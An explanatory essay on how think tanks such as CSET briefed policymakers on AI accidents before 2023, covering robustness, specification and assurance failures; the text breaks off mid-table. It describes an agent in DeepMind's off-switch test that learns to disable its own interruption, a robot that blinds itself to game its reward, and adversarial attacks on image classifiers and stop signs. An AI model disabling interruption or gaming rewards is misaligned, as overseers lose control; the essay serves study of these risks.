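# What think tanks told policymakers about AI accidents and safety before 2023

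## Who wrote about AI safety for policymakers, and why

Between 2020 and 2022, a small number of research institutes, most of them American, published short reports to teach government officials how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail. The reports avoid technical language, and most suggest what a government might do. Several came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Some reports deal with AI accidents, in which an AI system causes harm that its designers and operators did not intend, and others deal with attacks that cause a system to make mistakes.

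### What AI could do in 2020 and 2021

The explainers are about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a CSET primer, covers the basics in three pages. The central part is the model, which contains anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until they match the patterns in a body of data. The program cannot distinguish the patterns its makers want it to learn from those they don't, such as human prejudices, so it learns whatever it can. The trained model then usually becomes one part of a larger system. A self-driving car may have one model for video, another for radar or laser readings, and a third that combines them and decides whether to brake. A human driver may be able to overrule the result.

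Two years earlier, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, had described the main training methods to much the same readers. It explains that in supervised learning, people label the data first. A programmer would struggle to write rules that distinguish a picture of an apple from one of a tomato, since both are round, red and shiny, but a program can learn the difference from enough labelled pictures of each. Unsupervised learning sorts unlabelled data into clusters, which helps a bank spot unusual payments. Reinforcement learning relies on feedback. For example, a program that plays a video game tries moves and keeps those that raise its score.

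These methods had produced striking results by the time the CSET explainers appeared. Machines had passed human performance on a standard test of image recognition in 2016. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, could learn Go, chess or the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate version for each. CNAS used this example to show how "narrow" AI still was. A system that beat people at one task could do badly when the setting changed. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in a text and could write stories on request. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) mentions it briefly in an endnote on fiction written by computers.

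Engineers can use control theory to show that an aircraft's systems are extremely unlikely to fail, but nobody could yet do the same for a machine learning system, as CSET pointed out in the overview that opens its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The overview uses "AI safety" to mean the search for technical remedies, and it sorts the problems into robustness (staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), specification (behaving as the designer intended) and assurance (being open to human analysis and understanding). It describes other difficulties, such as how to train operators or fit AI into existing networks, as important but outside its subject.

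### A $55 million think tank

CSET opened in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's giving. The foundation follows effective altruism, an approach to charity that picks causes by the good each dollar can be expected to do. The grant was its largest on AI and about half of all it had given to the subject by then, a total that Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* puts at a little over $110 million.

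Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for the foundation, told Inside Philanthropy that he and his colleagues had noticed "a lot of demand for advice about AI policy in D.C." over the previous couple of years. Jason Matheny had the idea for the centre and became its first director. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the American intelligence services, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018.

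Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the page on which the foundation explains the grant, lists three goals that CSET had set itself:

- to assess developments in key technologies around the world, above all in countries of interest to American policymakers;
- to write reports and give briefings for policy communities, with practical options;
- to train staff, students and others for important roles in policy.

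CSET's founding team suited a security audience. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, William Hannas at the Central Intelligence Agency, and Michael Sulmeyer at the Pentagon. James Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had instead advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, and had then studied the Chinese AI field from Beijing. She co-wrote *AI Accidents* and the *Key Concepts* series, the CSET explainers most directly concerned with safety.

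Open Philanthropy lists two further grants to CSET, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021, which bring the total for its three grants to $101.92 million. CSET put the last grant at $42 million and announced "more than $100 million" for 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with either figure. It also reported more than 50 full-time staff and 120 reports. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network also contributed. Murdick, who had become director by then, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant "was basically a risk: Let's try this", and that the new one was a validation. He also argued that long-term funding let researchers choose the most important topics without having to meet short-term deliverables. As director, he had good reason to describe his funding that way, but the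 size and length of the grants make the claim plausible.

### Accidents, emergent effects and the fear of early regulation

Open Philanthropy expected governments to act on AI more often as the technology advanced. It reasoned that funding decisions and regulation could do great good or great harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019, so it wanted officials to have sound advice available before they acted. It believed that some of the most important risks of advanced AI were "accidents or emergent effects", and that people who worked on national security paid too little attention to these because they were focused on staying ahead of rival countries.

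The foundation took this diagnosis from *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig accepts that the American armed forces have good reason to seek technological superiority, but he denies that superiority is the same as security. He draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks to argue that new technologies that are complex, opaque and interact with one another will produce accidents, sabotage and what he calls emergent effects, which appear only in a system as a whole. He cites the First World War as an emergent effect of how countries adapted to new technology.

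Danzig argues that deterrence, which is how superiority is supposed to provide safety, doesn't prevent accidents because it only influences what an enemy intends to do. New technologies also soon spread, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. The number of interactions that can go wrong therefore rises as the United States achieves the superiority it seeks. In a passage that Inside Philanthropy reproduces, he compares the result to loading more and more bullets into more and more revolvers "held to the head of humanity".

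Danzig also takes little comfort from the usual reassurance that a human being will stay "in the loop" and approve what the machine does, because he judges the benefit to be small and shrinking. "We can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think," he told the defence news site Breaking Defense in *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), and he urged designers to build in safeguards from the start. He also advises the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to choose designs that fail gently and recover quickly. He wants it to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties, since a virus or an AI system that another country releases by mistake could do damage in the United States. He admits that no one can reliably estimate the risks he describes and that he sees no way to eliminate them.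 His case therefore rests on analogy with older technologies, which gives good reason to expect accidents but little idea of how often or how badly AI would fail.

Open Philanthropy applied the argument to AI. Its examples of emergent effects included arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks early for fear of losing its weapons. Later writers called these structural risks because they arise from how a technology changes the incentives of the countries that hold it, without any single failure or bad intent. The foundation wrote that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make both kinds of danger much worse, and that officials who took them seriously could reduce them.

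Open Philanthropy funded the Danzig report whose argument it later relied on when it funded CSET. A grant in August 2017 allowed Danzig to produce *Technology Roulette*, and the foundation later gave CNAS another $400,352 so that he could take the report's ideas to American officials and to security leaders abroad. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* dates the second grant to September 2018, four months before CSET opened. The CSET grant page mentions only the outreach grant. Danzig may well be right, but his report and the CSET grant should not count as two separate findings that Washington was neglecting accidents.

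The foundation also had doubts about the grant, and published them. It considered the risks of advanced AI "speculative and poorly understood", so useful advice might not yet be possible. It also worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could come too early and do harm, and that CSET might bring this about by drawing attention to the subject. This worry is relevant for readers who find the later explainers' recommendations to governments modest, but the foundation trusted CSET to be cautious, and the grant page placed no condition on what its researchers could recommend. The foundation also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Murdick succeeded him, and the support grew.

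### The documents

CSET's explainers had forerunners. *Technology Roulette* and the CNAS primer on AI appeared within three weeks of each other in 2018. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, wrote the primer's preface. In August 2018, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* compared common fears about military AI with the actual risks. CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, did the work under a federal contract.

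Other institutes published on related subjects in 2020. Will Hunt's paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, drew lessons for AI safety from aviation, and Arnold and Toner cite it on sensitive industries that may be slow to adopt AI. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation long associated with the American armed forces, studied ethical concerns about military AI, and Lohn cites their report. Herpig's *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), examined the machine-learning supply chain from an information-security point of view.

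Rudner and Toner (2021) date the third brief in the *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series, on interpretability, to March 2021. It came after the overview and the brief on robustness. The brief on specification followed in December, according to the notes to CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*.

| Date | Document | Author and institute | Form and length | Subject and intended reader |
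|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 (precursor) | *Technology Roulette* | Danzig, CNAS | Report | Loss of control over new technology; the national security community |
| June 2018 (precursor) | *Artificial Intelligence* | CNAS | Primer | AI and international security; policymakers |
| August 2018 (precursor) | *AI and Autonomy in War* | CNA | Report | Fears about military AI; states and the international community |
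| 2020 | *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* | Morgan and colleagues, RAND | Report | Ethical concerns about military AI |
| August 2020 | *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* | Hunt, Berkeley | Paper | Lessons from aviation |
| October 2020 | *Securing Artificial Intelligence* | Herpig, SNV | Paper | Security of the machine learning supply chain |
| December 2020 | *Hacking AI* | Lohn, CSET | Primer, 19 pages before notes | Attacks on machine learning; policymakers, above all in national security |
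| March to December 2021 | *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, first four briefs | Rudner and Toner, CSET | Series of issue briefs | Robustness, interpretability and specification; a policy audience |
| July 2021 | *AI Accidents* | Arnold and Toner, CSET | Policy brief, 20 pages before notes | How AI fails and what to do; American policymakers |

The people behind these documents belonged to a small network. When CNAS launched Danzig's report on 4 June 2018, the speakers included a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an office director from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Jeff Alstott, a programme manager at IARPA. Two and a half years later Lohn thanked Alstott for his comments on *Hacking AI*. Herpig's paper and *AI Accidents* both acknowledge Igor Mikolic-Torreira of CSET. So some officials knew the argument about accidents early and at first hand, but attendance at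 a launch does not show that anyone changed a policy because of it.

In 2023 governments began to focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and on the severe harm they might cause through dangerous abilities or loss of control. Had the explainers prepared officials to take those risks seriously, or did that year's language and proposals come mostly from other sources?

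## What counted as an AI accident

Machine-learning researchers were writing about "accidents" several years before CSET's explainers appeared. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour that can result from poor design of AI systems. Arnold and Toner cite the paper when they describe how fragile modern AI is. The paper later gives a broader definition, in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. This definition covers such results even when the system was not badly designed.

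"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show how a system can depart from its designer's intentions, and draws five research problems from the example. The designer may choose the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for finding no mess could knock over a vase because it cleans faster that way (a side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask people about every object it finds (scalable oversight). Even with the correct objective, a robot with too little experience might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration) or carry its office habits into a factory. The factory case is an example of distributional shift, a difference between the data a system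 learned from and the data it meets in use.

Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but they treated accidents as a separate problem. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing up superintelligent machines, and that extreme scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Arnold and Toner, writing for CSET, also emphasized practical systems, but they included attacks and discrimination. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, treats the definitions from Amodei's group and CSET as versions of one common idea, and both contain the word "unintended". The paper quotes Wikipedia's definition, which also includes misuse.

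### Accident, misuse and structure

By early 2019 analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, defines accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is the unethical use of AI. Malicious use is the clearest case, and one of the article's examples is a faked video made for political disruption.

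Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this division hides too much because it focuses on the last step before the harm, when a person misused a machine or a machine behaved in a way nobody intended. They propose also taking a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes the incentives of the people and countries around it. Their example is the First World War, which Danzig had also used. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but they may still have helped to start a war. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country find another's hidden missiles, which could create the "use it or lose it" pressure that worried Open Philanthropy.

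The label affects the remedy. Someone who sees an accident will want more careful engineers, or systems that people can understand and that cope with errors. Misuse calls for punishment and limits on access. Structural risk may remain even if one engineer or criminal behaves better, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to regulation, liability and agreements between countries.

They use the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018 to show how far the labels overlap. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. The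 death was an accident in that nobody intended it, but better vision software would not have prevented it. Arnold and Toner keep the distinction between accidents and misuse, and treat this kind of pressure as something that makes accidents more likely.

### How DeepMind's categories reached CSET

CSET's three categories began as two in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which describes a set of tests built at DeepMind. In each test, a program moves around a grid of at most ten cells by ten, and its behavior is scored in two ways. The program sees the reward function, *R*, and learns to raise it. The researchers also use a performance function, *R*\*, which is hidden from the program and measures what they actually want. If the two functions are identical and the program still does badly, it has a robustness problem. If they differ, the test poses a specification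 problem, because the program learns to raise a score that leaves out part of what its designers care about.

In the off-switch test, a program crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. On the way it must pass through a cell that stops it half of the time, which represents a person who needs to interrupt it. A button away from the direct path disables the interruption. The program scores highest by taking the detour to press the button, but Leike and colleagues want a program that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Because the visible score, *R*, differs from the hidden one, *R*\*, they class this as a specification problem. They class distributional shift under robustness, along with adversaries who may try to harm the program. They tried two standard learning programs, which became good at raising the visible score but did poorly on the hidden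 one in the specification tests. They expected this, since neither program had any means of dealing with the problem.

They left out interpretability (whether people can understand how a system works) and formal verification (mathematically proving that it behaves correctly), which they considered important but hard to turn into grid puzzles. Pedro Ortega, a co-author, helped add a third category the next year. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), a notice on the forum LessWrong dated 27 September, announced a post in which Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance.

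The route from there to CSET is on record. In their acknowledgments Arnold and Toner credit Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind safety team with the three-part framework, and they thank Maini for feedback. They define the categories as kinds of failure:

- A robustness failure occurs when abnormal or unexpected inputs cause a system to malfunction.
- A specification failure occurs when a system tries to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended.
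- An assurance failure occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it operates.

The boundaries between the categories shifted from one publication to another. CSET's overview describes assurance mainly as analysing and understanding a system, whereas Arnold and Toner also include control. They class a system's resistance to human control as an assurance problem, but DeepMind, in its off-switch test, treats a similar problem as one of specification. Because the same failure can belong to two categories, they work better as a checklist than as separate boxes. Researchers still find them useful. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on text versions of the DeepMind grids and keeps the division between robustness and specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides similar work by stages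 taken from safety engineering: specify the properties a system should have, validate that they are desirable, design the system to meet them, and verify that it does.

### Twelve invented accidents

Arnold and Toner contrast AI accidents with deliberate misuse but never formally define the term. They explain the idea through twelve short stories, each about a fictional failure of a technology that existed or, in their view, soon would. Six stories illustrate robustness, three specification and three assurance. Most name an invented company or product, and several end in deaths.

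Arnold and Toner describe the stories as fictional but plausible and say that most are based on real incidents. Their endnotes name an inspiration for ten of the twelve. Two of these inspirations come from works about older machines: sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) and CNAS senior fellow Paul Scharre's report for the think tank, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

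| Failure | Scenario | Inspiration in the endnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Cancer detector misdiagnoses Black users | A magazine article warning that AI dermatology could leave dark-skinned patients behind |
| Robustness | Bus advertisement triggers face recognition | A face on a bus advertisement that fooled a Chinese AI system |
| Robustness | Phantom missile launches | The Soviet false alarm of 1983; the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655 |
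| Robustness | AI-driven blackouts, part 1 | Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018; Google's data centres |
| Robustness | Chemical controller fails in windstorm | No source |
| Robustness | Insurgents trick targeting system | Research that fooled image recognition with altered objects and street signs |
| Specification | AI-driven blackouts, part 2 | No source |
| Specification | Wall of fire | Navigation apps that, according to drivers, sent them into the California fires |
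| Specification | Microelectronic meltdown | A program that played *Super Mario Bros.*; a cyberattack that caused physical damage |
| Assurance | AI fails on the high seas | A page in Perrow |
| Assurance | Ambulance chaos | A page in Scharre; navigation apps that make traffic worse |
| Assurance | Autopilot fights back | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes |

The ambulance story shows how Arnold and Toner adapted a real incident to AI. In the story, hospital routing software goes wrong throughout New York when the calendar turns to 1 January. They cite a page of Scharre about eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Arnold and Toner changed the trigger from a longitude to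 a date, and the system from a rule-based military computer to a learning system in a city.

This method makes the stories believable, but it weakens them as evidence about machine learning, because people caused the false alert in Hawaii, attackers caused the damage behind the microelectronics story, and the F-22 ran conventional software. Arnold and Toner give separate evidence that AI was already doing harm, including crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests after false face matches, and a hospital algorithm that could have given patients of colour worse care. The claim that AI accidents would grow to the size of a regional blackout or a war depends instead on the expectation that AI would spread and on the comparison with older technologies.

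### Five conditions that make accidents more likely

After the stories, Arnold and Toner list five risk factors for severe accidents: competitive pressure, complexity, speed, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one system. They cite Perrow on complexity and two of Scharre's later essays on speed and competition. They cite Scharre's 2016 report only as a source for the ambulance story, although it discusses most of the five factors more fully.

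Perrow argued that complexity and "tight coupling" together make a major accident more likely over time, whatever safety measures people take. A system is complex in his sense when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. It is tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

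Scharre explains the mechanism with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Arnold and Toner apply the idea to a factory machine with thousands of sensors, some of which use AI, where a wrong output could spread through many other parts and be hard to trace to its source. They don't use the term "tight coupling", but their point about speed partly overlaps with it.

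Speed matters because people can limit the damage only if they have time to act. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before someone corrects it. He compares two weapons that home in on radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has selected, while the Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same targeting fault, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target. A civilian example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes after an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. High-speed trading programs appear to have made the fall worse, though later research disputed the official account of what started it.

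Arnold and Toner think competition makes accidents more likely before a system goes into use, because a company or an army that fears falling behind will deploy software with known faults, or cut testing and training. Scharre's 2016 report describes the danger once rival systems meet. Opponents hide how their machines work, try to deceive each other's machines, and leave little time to check. After the stock market crash of 2010, regulators could require exchanges to halt trading when prices fell too fast, but no equivalent authority can halt a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide alone whether to believe it. There was a hotline to Washington, but Moscow would have had little reason to trust the answer. Petrov reported a malfunction because he judged that a real first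 strike would involve more than five missiles.

Unlike Petrov, many users trust their machines. Arnold and Toner point out that a simple interface hides how error-prone a system is, so untrained people rely on it too much, and even trained people lose concentration over long periods. Scharre cites the Patriot air defence system's record during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery's computer misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the device that should have identified the jet as friendly failed, and the operator approved the shot that killed the crew. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Nine days later another battery shot down an American Navy jet after its operator brought the battery to readiness while it was set to fire automatically. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

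Finally, identical copies of a system share its faults. If every car in a fleet uses the same image-recognition program, a flaw in the program can make any of them crash, just as hackers who find a hole in Microsoft Windows can attack thousands of computers. Arnold and Toner give no source for this factor, but Scharre makes the same argument about weapons. He writes that people make different mistakes from one another, and that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Of the five factors, this is the most specific to software. A system that makes fewer errors than a human operator could still do more damage if many copies fail at once.

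Perrow's theory suggests that such accidents are inevitable. Scharre largely accepts this, so he wants people to remain as a fail-safe. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses an earlier Patriot failure as a counterexample to the theory. In the last days of the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, because its software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* also rejects Perrow's approach and proposes one based on system safety. Arnold and Toner draw on both views. They expect even the rarest malfunctions to occur once AI is everywhere, but they also complain that people dismiss known risks and fail to make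 obvious fixes. They hope people will learn from shared accident reports, which can prevent accidents only if some are preventable, and Dhahran is good evidence that some are.

### Attacks, bias and machines that don't learn

Arnold and Toner's stories include cases that are hard to call accidents. In one, the US Air Force uses a program called Elendil to pick out enemy vehicles in drone footage. Insurgents steal its source code from a contractor and use it to design patterns that the program reliably misreads. They paint "non-enemy" patterns on the roofs of their own vehicles and "enemy" patterns on school buses parked nearby. The next morning Elendil raises the alarm and analysts hastily order strikes. The strikes kill 140 children, and the insurgents' leader escapes.

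From the insurgents' side this is plainly an attack, but it doesn't quite fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of misuse, because the insurgents deceive someone else's AI system instead of using one. Amodei and colleagues would probably have counted it as a security problem and left it out. DeepMind's framework, which CSET borrowed, includes it because a system should withstand hostile inputs as well as unusual ones. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement", which Scharre quotes, covers harm to people whom the operators did not mean to target, and no analyst meant to kill children. The strike is therefore an accident from the Air Force's point of view. Calling it one is useful to officials, because they are responsible for the system and can test it against such tricks, but it could also distract them from the stolen code.

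A second story concerns a phone app for detecting skin cancer, trained and tested mainly on data from northern Europe, which misses cancers on dark skin and costs hundreds of lives. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a separate subject, but the failure is a clear example of distributional shift. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write of "accidental algorithmic bias". The failure was an accident, because the developers didn't intend it, and also discrimination, because of who suffered. Calling it only an accident risks making the choice of data look like bad luck, when the developers could have checked which patients their data included. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 paper's problems with real cases and focuses on aspects that the technical frameworks do not adequately address.

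Arnold and Toner use the Boeing 737 MAX as their main example of competitive pressure and as the model for their story about an autopilot that resists its pilots, but they acknowledge that it used no machine learning. Boeing developed the aircraft in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed hundreds of people. The case supports what Arnold and Toner say about haste and about machines that pilots struggle to overrule, but not their claim that machine learning is unusually fragile. The AI Incident Database, an online collection of AI failures, nonetheless lists the crashes as incident 3, so people who counted "AI accidents" in 2021 were not all counting the same thing.

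### Whether an accident can be someone's fault

Critics of the term "accident" object that it suggests nobody is to blame. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online discussion of existential risk from AI, a contributor named David describes disasters that nobody intends but that result from negligence. He thinks the negligence makes "accident" the wrong word, so these disasters would fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Uber's disabled brake is a real example on a smaller scale.

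Rohin Shah replied in the same discussion that when a product is involved, people can call something an accident and still blame the company, as they do with Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. He conceded that "accident" does convey a lack of blame outside the deployment of a technology or product.

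Aviation supports Shah's reading. American crash investigators determine a probable cause and recommend changes but leave liability to the courts, so an official finding that a crash was an accident doesn't clear anyone of responsibility. Scharre describes several causes of the crash of Air France Flight 447, which went down in the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots made a series of errors, partly because poor displays and opaque automation left them confused about what the aircraft was doing. Each cause is something the manufacturer, the airline or whoever trains the crews can address. The Patriot inquiries also led the Army to correct the faults and change how it trained operators.

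Blame can also make an accident harder to explain. Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Normal Accidents* recounts one of Perrow's cases, in which an oil rig and a mine interacted so badly that Lake Peigneur drained in seven hours, though nobody died. The parties blamed one another and did not examine how the rig, the mine and the lake had come to depend on each other.

Some later definitions are narrower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "accident" for harm that occurs even though developers mean well and follow reasonable safety practices, and it classes systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes separately as misalignment. Arnold and Toner use the term more broadly, since they expect accidents where organisations use AI recklessly or skimp on testing. An official who read "accident" in the narrower sense would have missed the cases that regulation could most easily prevent.

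## Robustness: failure on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs

In most of Arnold and Toner's six robustness stories, ordinary events expose a system to data that its developers did not prepare it for, a problem called distributional shift. In the story about the insurgents, an enemy designs the input. Researchers call this an adversarial example, and the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice.

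### A skin-cancer app with a good average

In the skin-cancer story, the app did very well in its developer's field tests. Arnold and Toner give no accuracy figures, but invented ones show how a good test result can hide the fault. Suppose the app is right 95% of the time on light skin and 60% of the time on dark skin, and that 2% of the test photographs show dark skin. The overall accuracy is then

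0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%.

This is less than one point below the score for light skin alone, so the developer has little reason to worry. After the release, 15% of the users have dark skin, and the accuracy becomes

0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 60% = 89.8%.

The app and its accuracy for each group are the same as before. Only the mix of users has changed. The 4.5-point fall understates the harm, because users with dark skin get a wrong answer 40% of the time, eight times as often as everyone else. They make up 15% of users and receive nearly 60% of the wrong answers.

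The developer could have found the problem by scoring each group separately, but would have needed more photographs to do it well. A test set of 1,000 photographs would contain only 20 of dark skin. The app would get about eight of them wrong, though the number could easily be five or eleven by chance. Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to missed cancers and false alarms. In the story, people die because they rely on the app to decide whether to see a doctor, so the number of missed cancers in each group matters most.

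Developers often test a program on data held back from the collection used to train it, so the test data have the same gaps as the training data. Gilmer warns in *The Robustness Problem*, a set of lecture slides from 2020, that such tests grossly overestimate how well a program will do in the real world. Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain made a related point in a talk summarised by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. He described a model that reads medical records and predicts whether a patient has diabetes, has anorexia or is healthy. It works if new patients resemble those in the training data, but real patients can be much more ambiguous.

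CSET's brief *Robustness and Adversarial Examples* (March 2021), by Rudner and Toner, introduces robustness with the example of a neural network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. The network will probably also recognise the two animals in colour, but it can't classify fish if it wasn't trained on any. This example makes the failure look easier to spot than it usually is. A program with only two labels can't label a fish correctly, and anyone can see that a fish is neither a cat nor a dog. The skin-cancer app has the right answer available but gives a believable wrong one. Rudner and Toner do warn that people can't always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model, and they use this point to lead into adversarial examples.

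### How invisible changes add up

A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of image-recognition program, shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, *x*, by a weight, *w*, that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose a positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means something else. An attacker wants to lower the score but may change each pixel by no more than a small amount, ε. The best plan is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total effect is

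ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the average absolute weight is 0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white, moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. A picture that scored 0.8 would then score −0.2 and get a different label.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights are about equally large, random changes typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundred times less than the attacker can. A program can therefore cope well with a grainy photograph and still fail against someone who knows its weights. The same attack on a picture of 100 pixels would move the score by only 0.01, because there are fewer pixels to change. Lohn makes this point without the arithmetic, writing that image recognition is vulnerable partly because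 each pixel is an input the attacker can alter.

An attacker with a copy of a neural network can calculate how a slight change to each pixel of an image would affect the network's answer. The attacker makes those changes, recalculates and repeats. Lohn used this method on a photograph of Healy Hall at Georgetown University, with a limit on how far any pixel could change. A common image-recognition program was 85.8% confident that the original showed a castle, a sensible answer since it had no label for universities. It was 99.9% confident that the altered version, which looks the same to a person, showed a triceratops. Lohn made many versions of the attack in one afternoon. None took more than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second on a free Google service.

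He had an exact copy of the program he attacked. He explains that the doctored picture would probably fool other image-recognition programs too, because programs trained for similar tasks tend to share weaknesses, but that making them all answer "triceratops" would be harder.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Lohn could set every pixel of his picture, but someone attacking a car's camera can alter only the objects in front of it, which the camera sees from changing distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested whether an attack could still work under these conditions.

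Eykholt and colleagues built two programs that classify road signs. One learned 17 common American signs and scored 91% in ordinary tests. The other learned German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and scored 95.7%. The researchers then had a computer search for a pattern that would make the program classify a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. The search used photographs taken under many conditions and artificially cropped or brightened versions of them. It confined the pattern to the surface of the sign and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce. The researchers shaped some of the patterns like graffiti, so that people who saw them would think nothing of them.

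In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. They counted an attack as successful only if the program read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position and gave the wrong answer they had chosen for the altered one. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, approached at up to 20 miles an hour, and checked every tenth frame.

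| Alteration to the stop sign | Program | Intended misreading | Stationary tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
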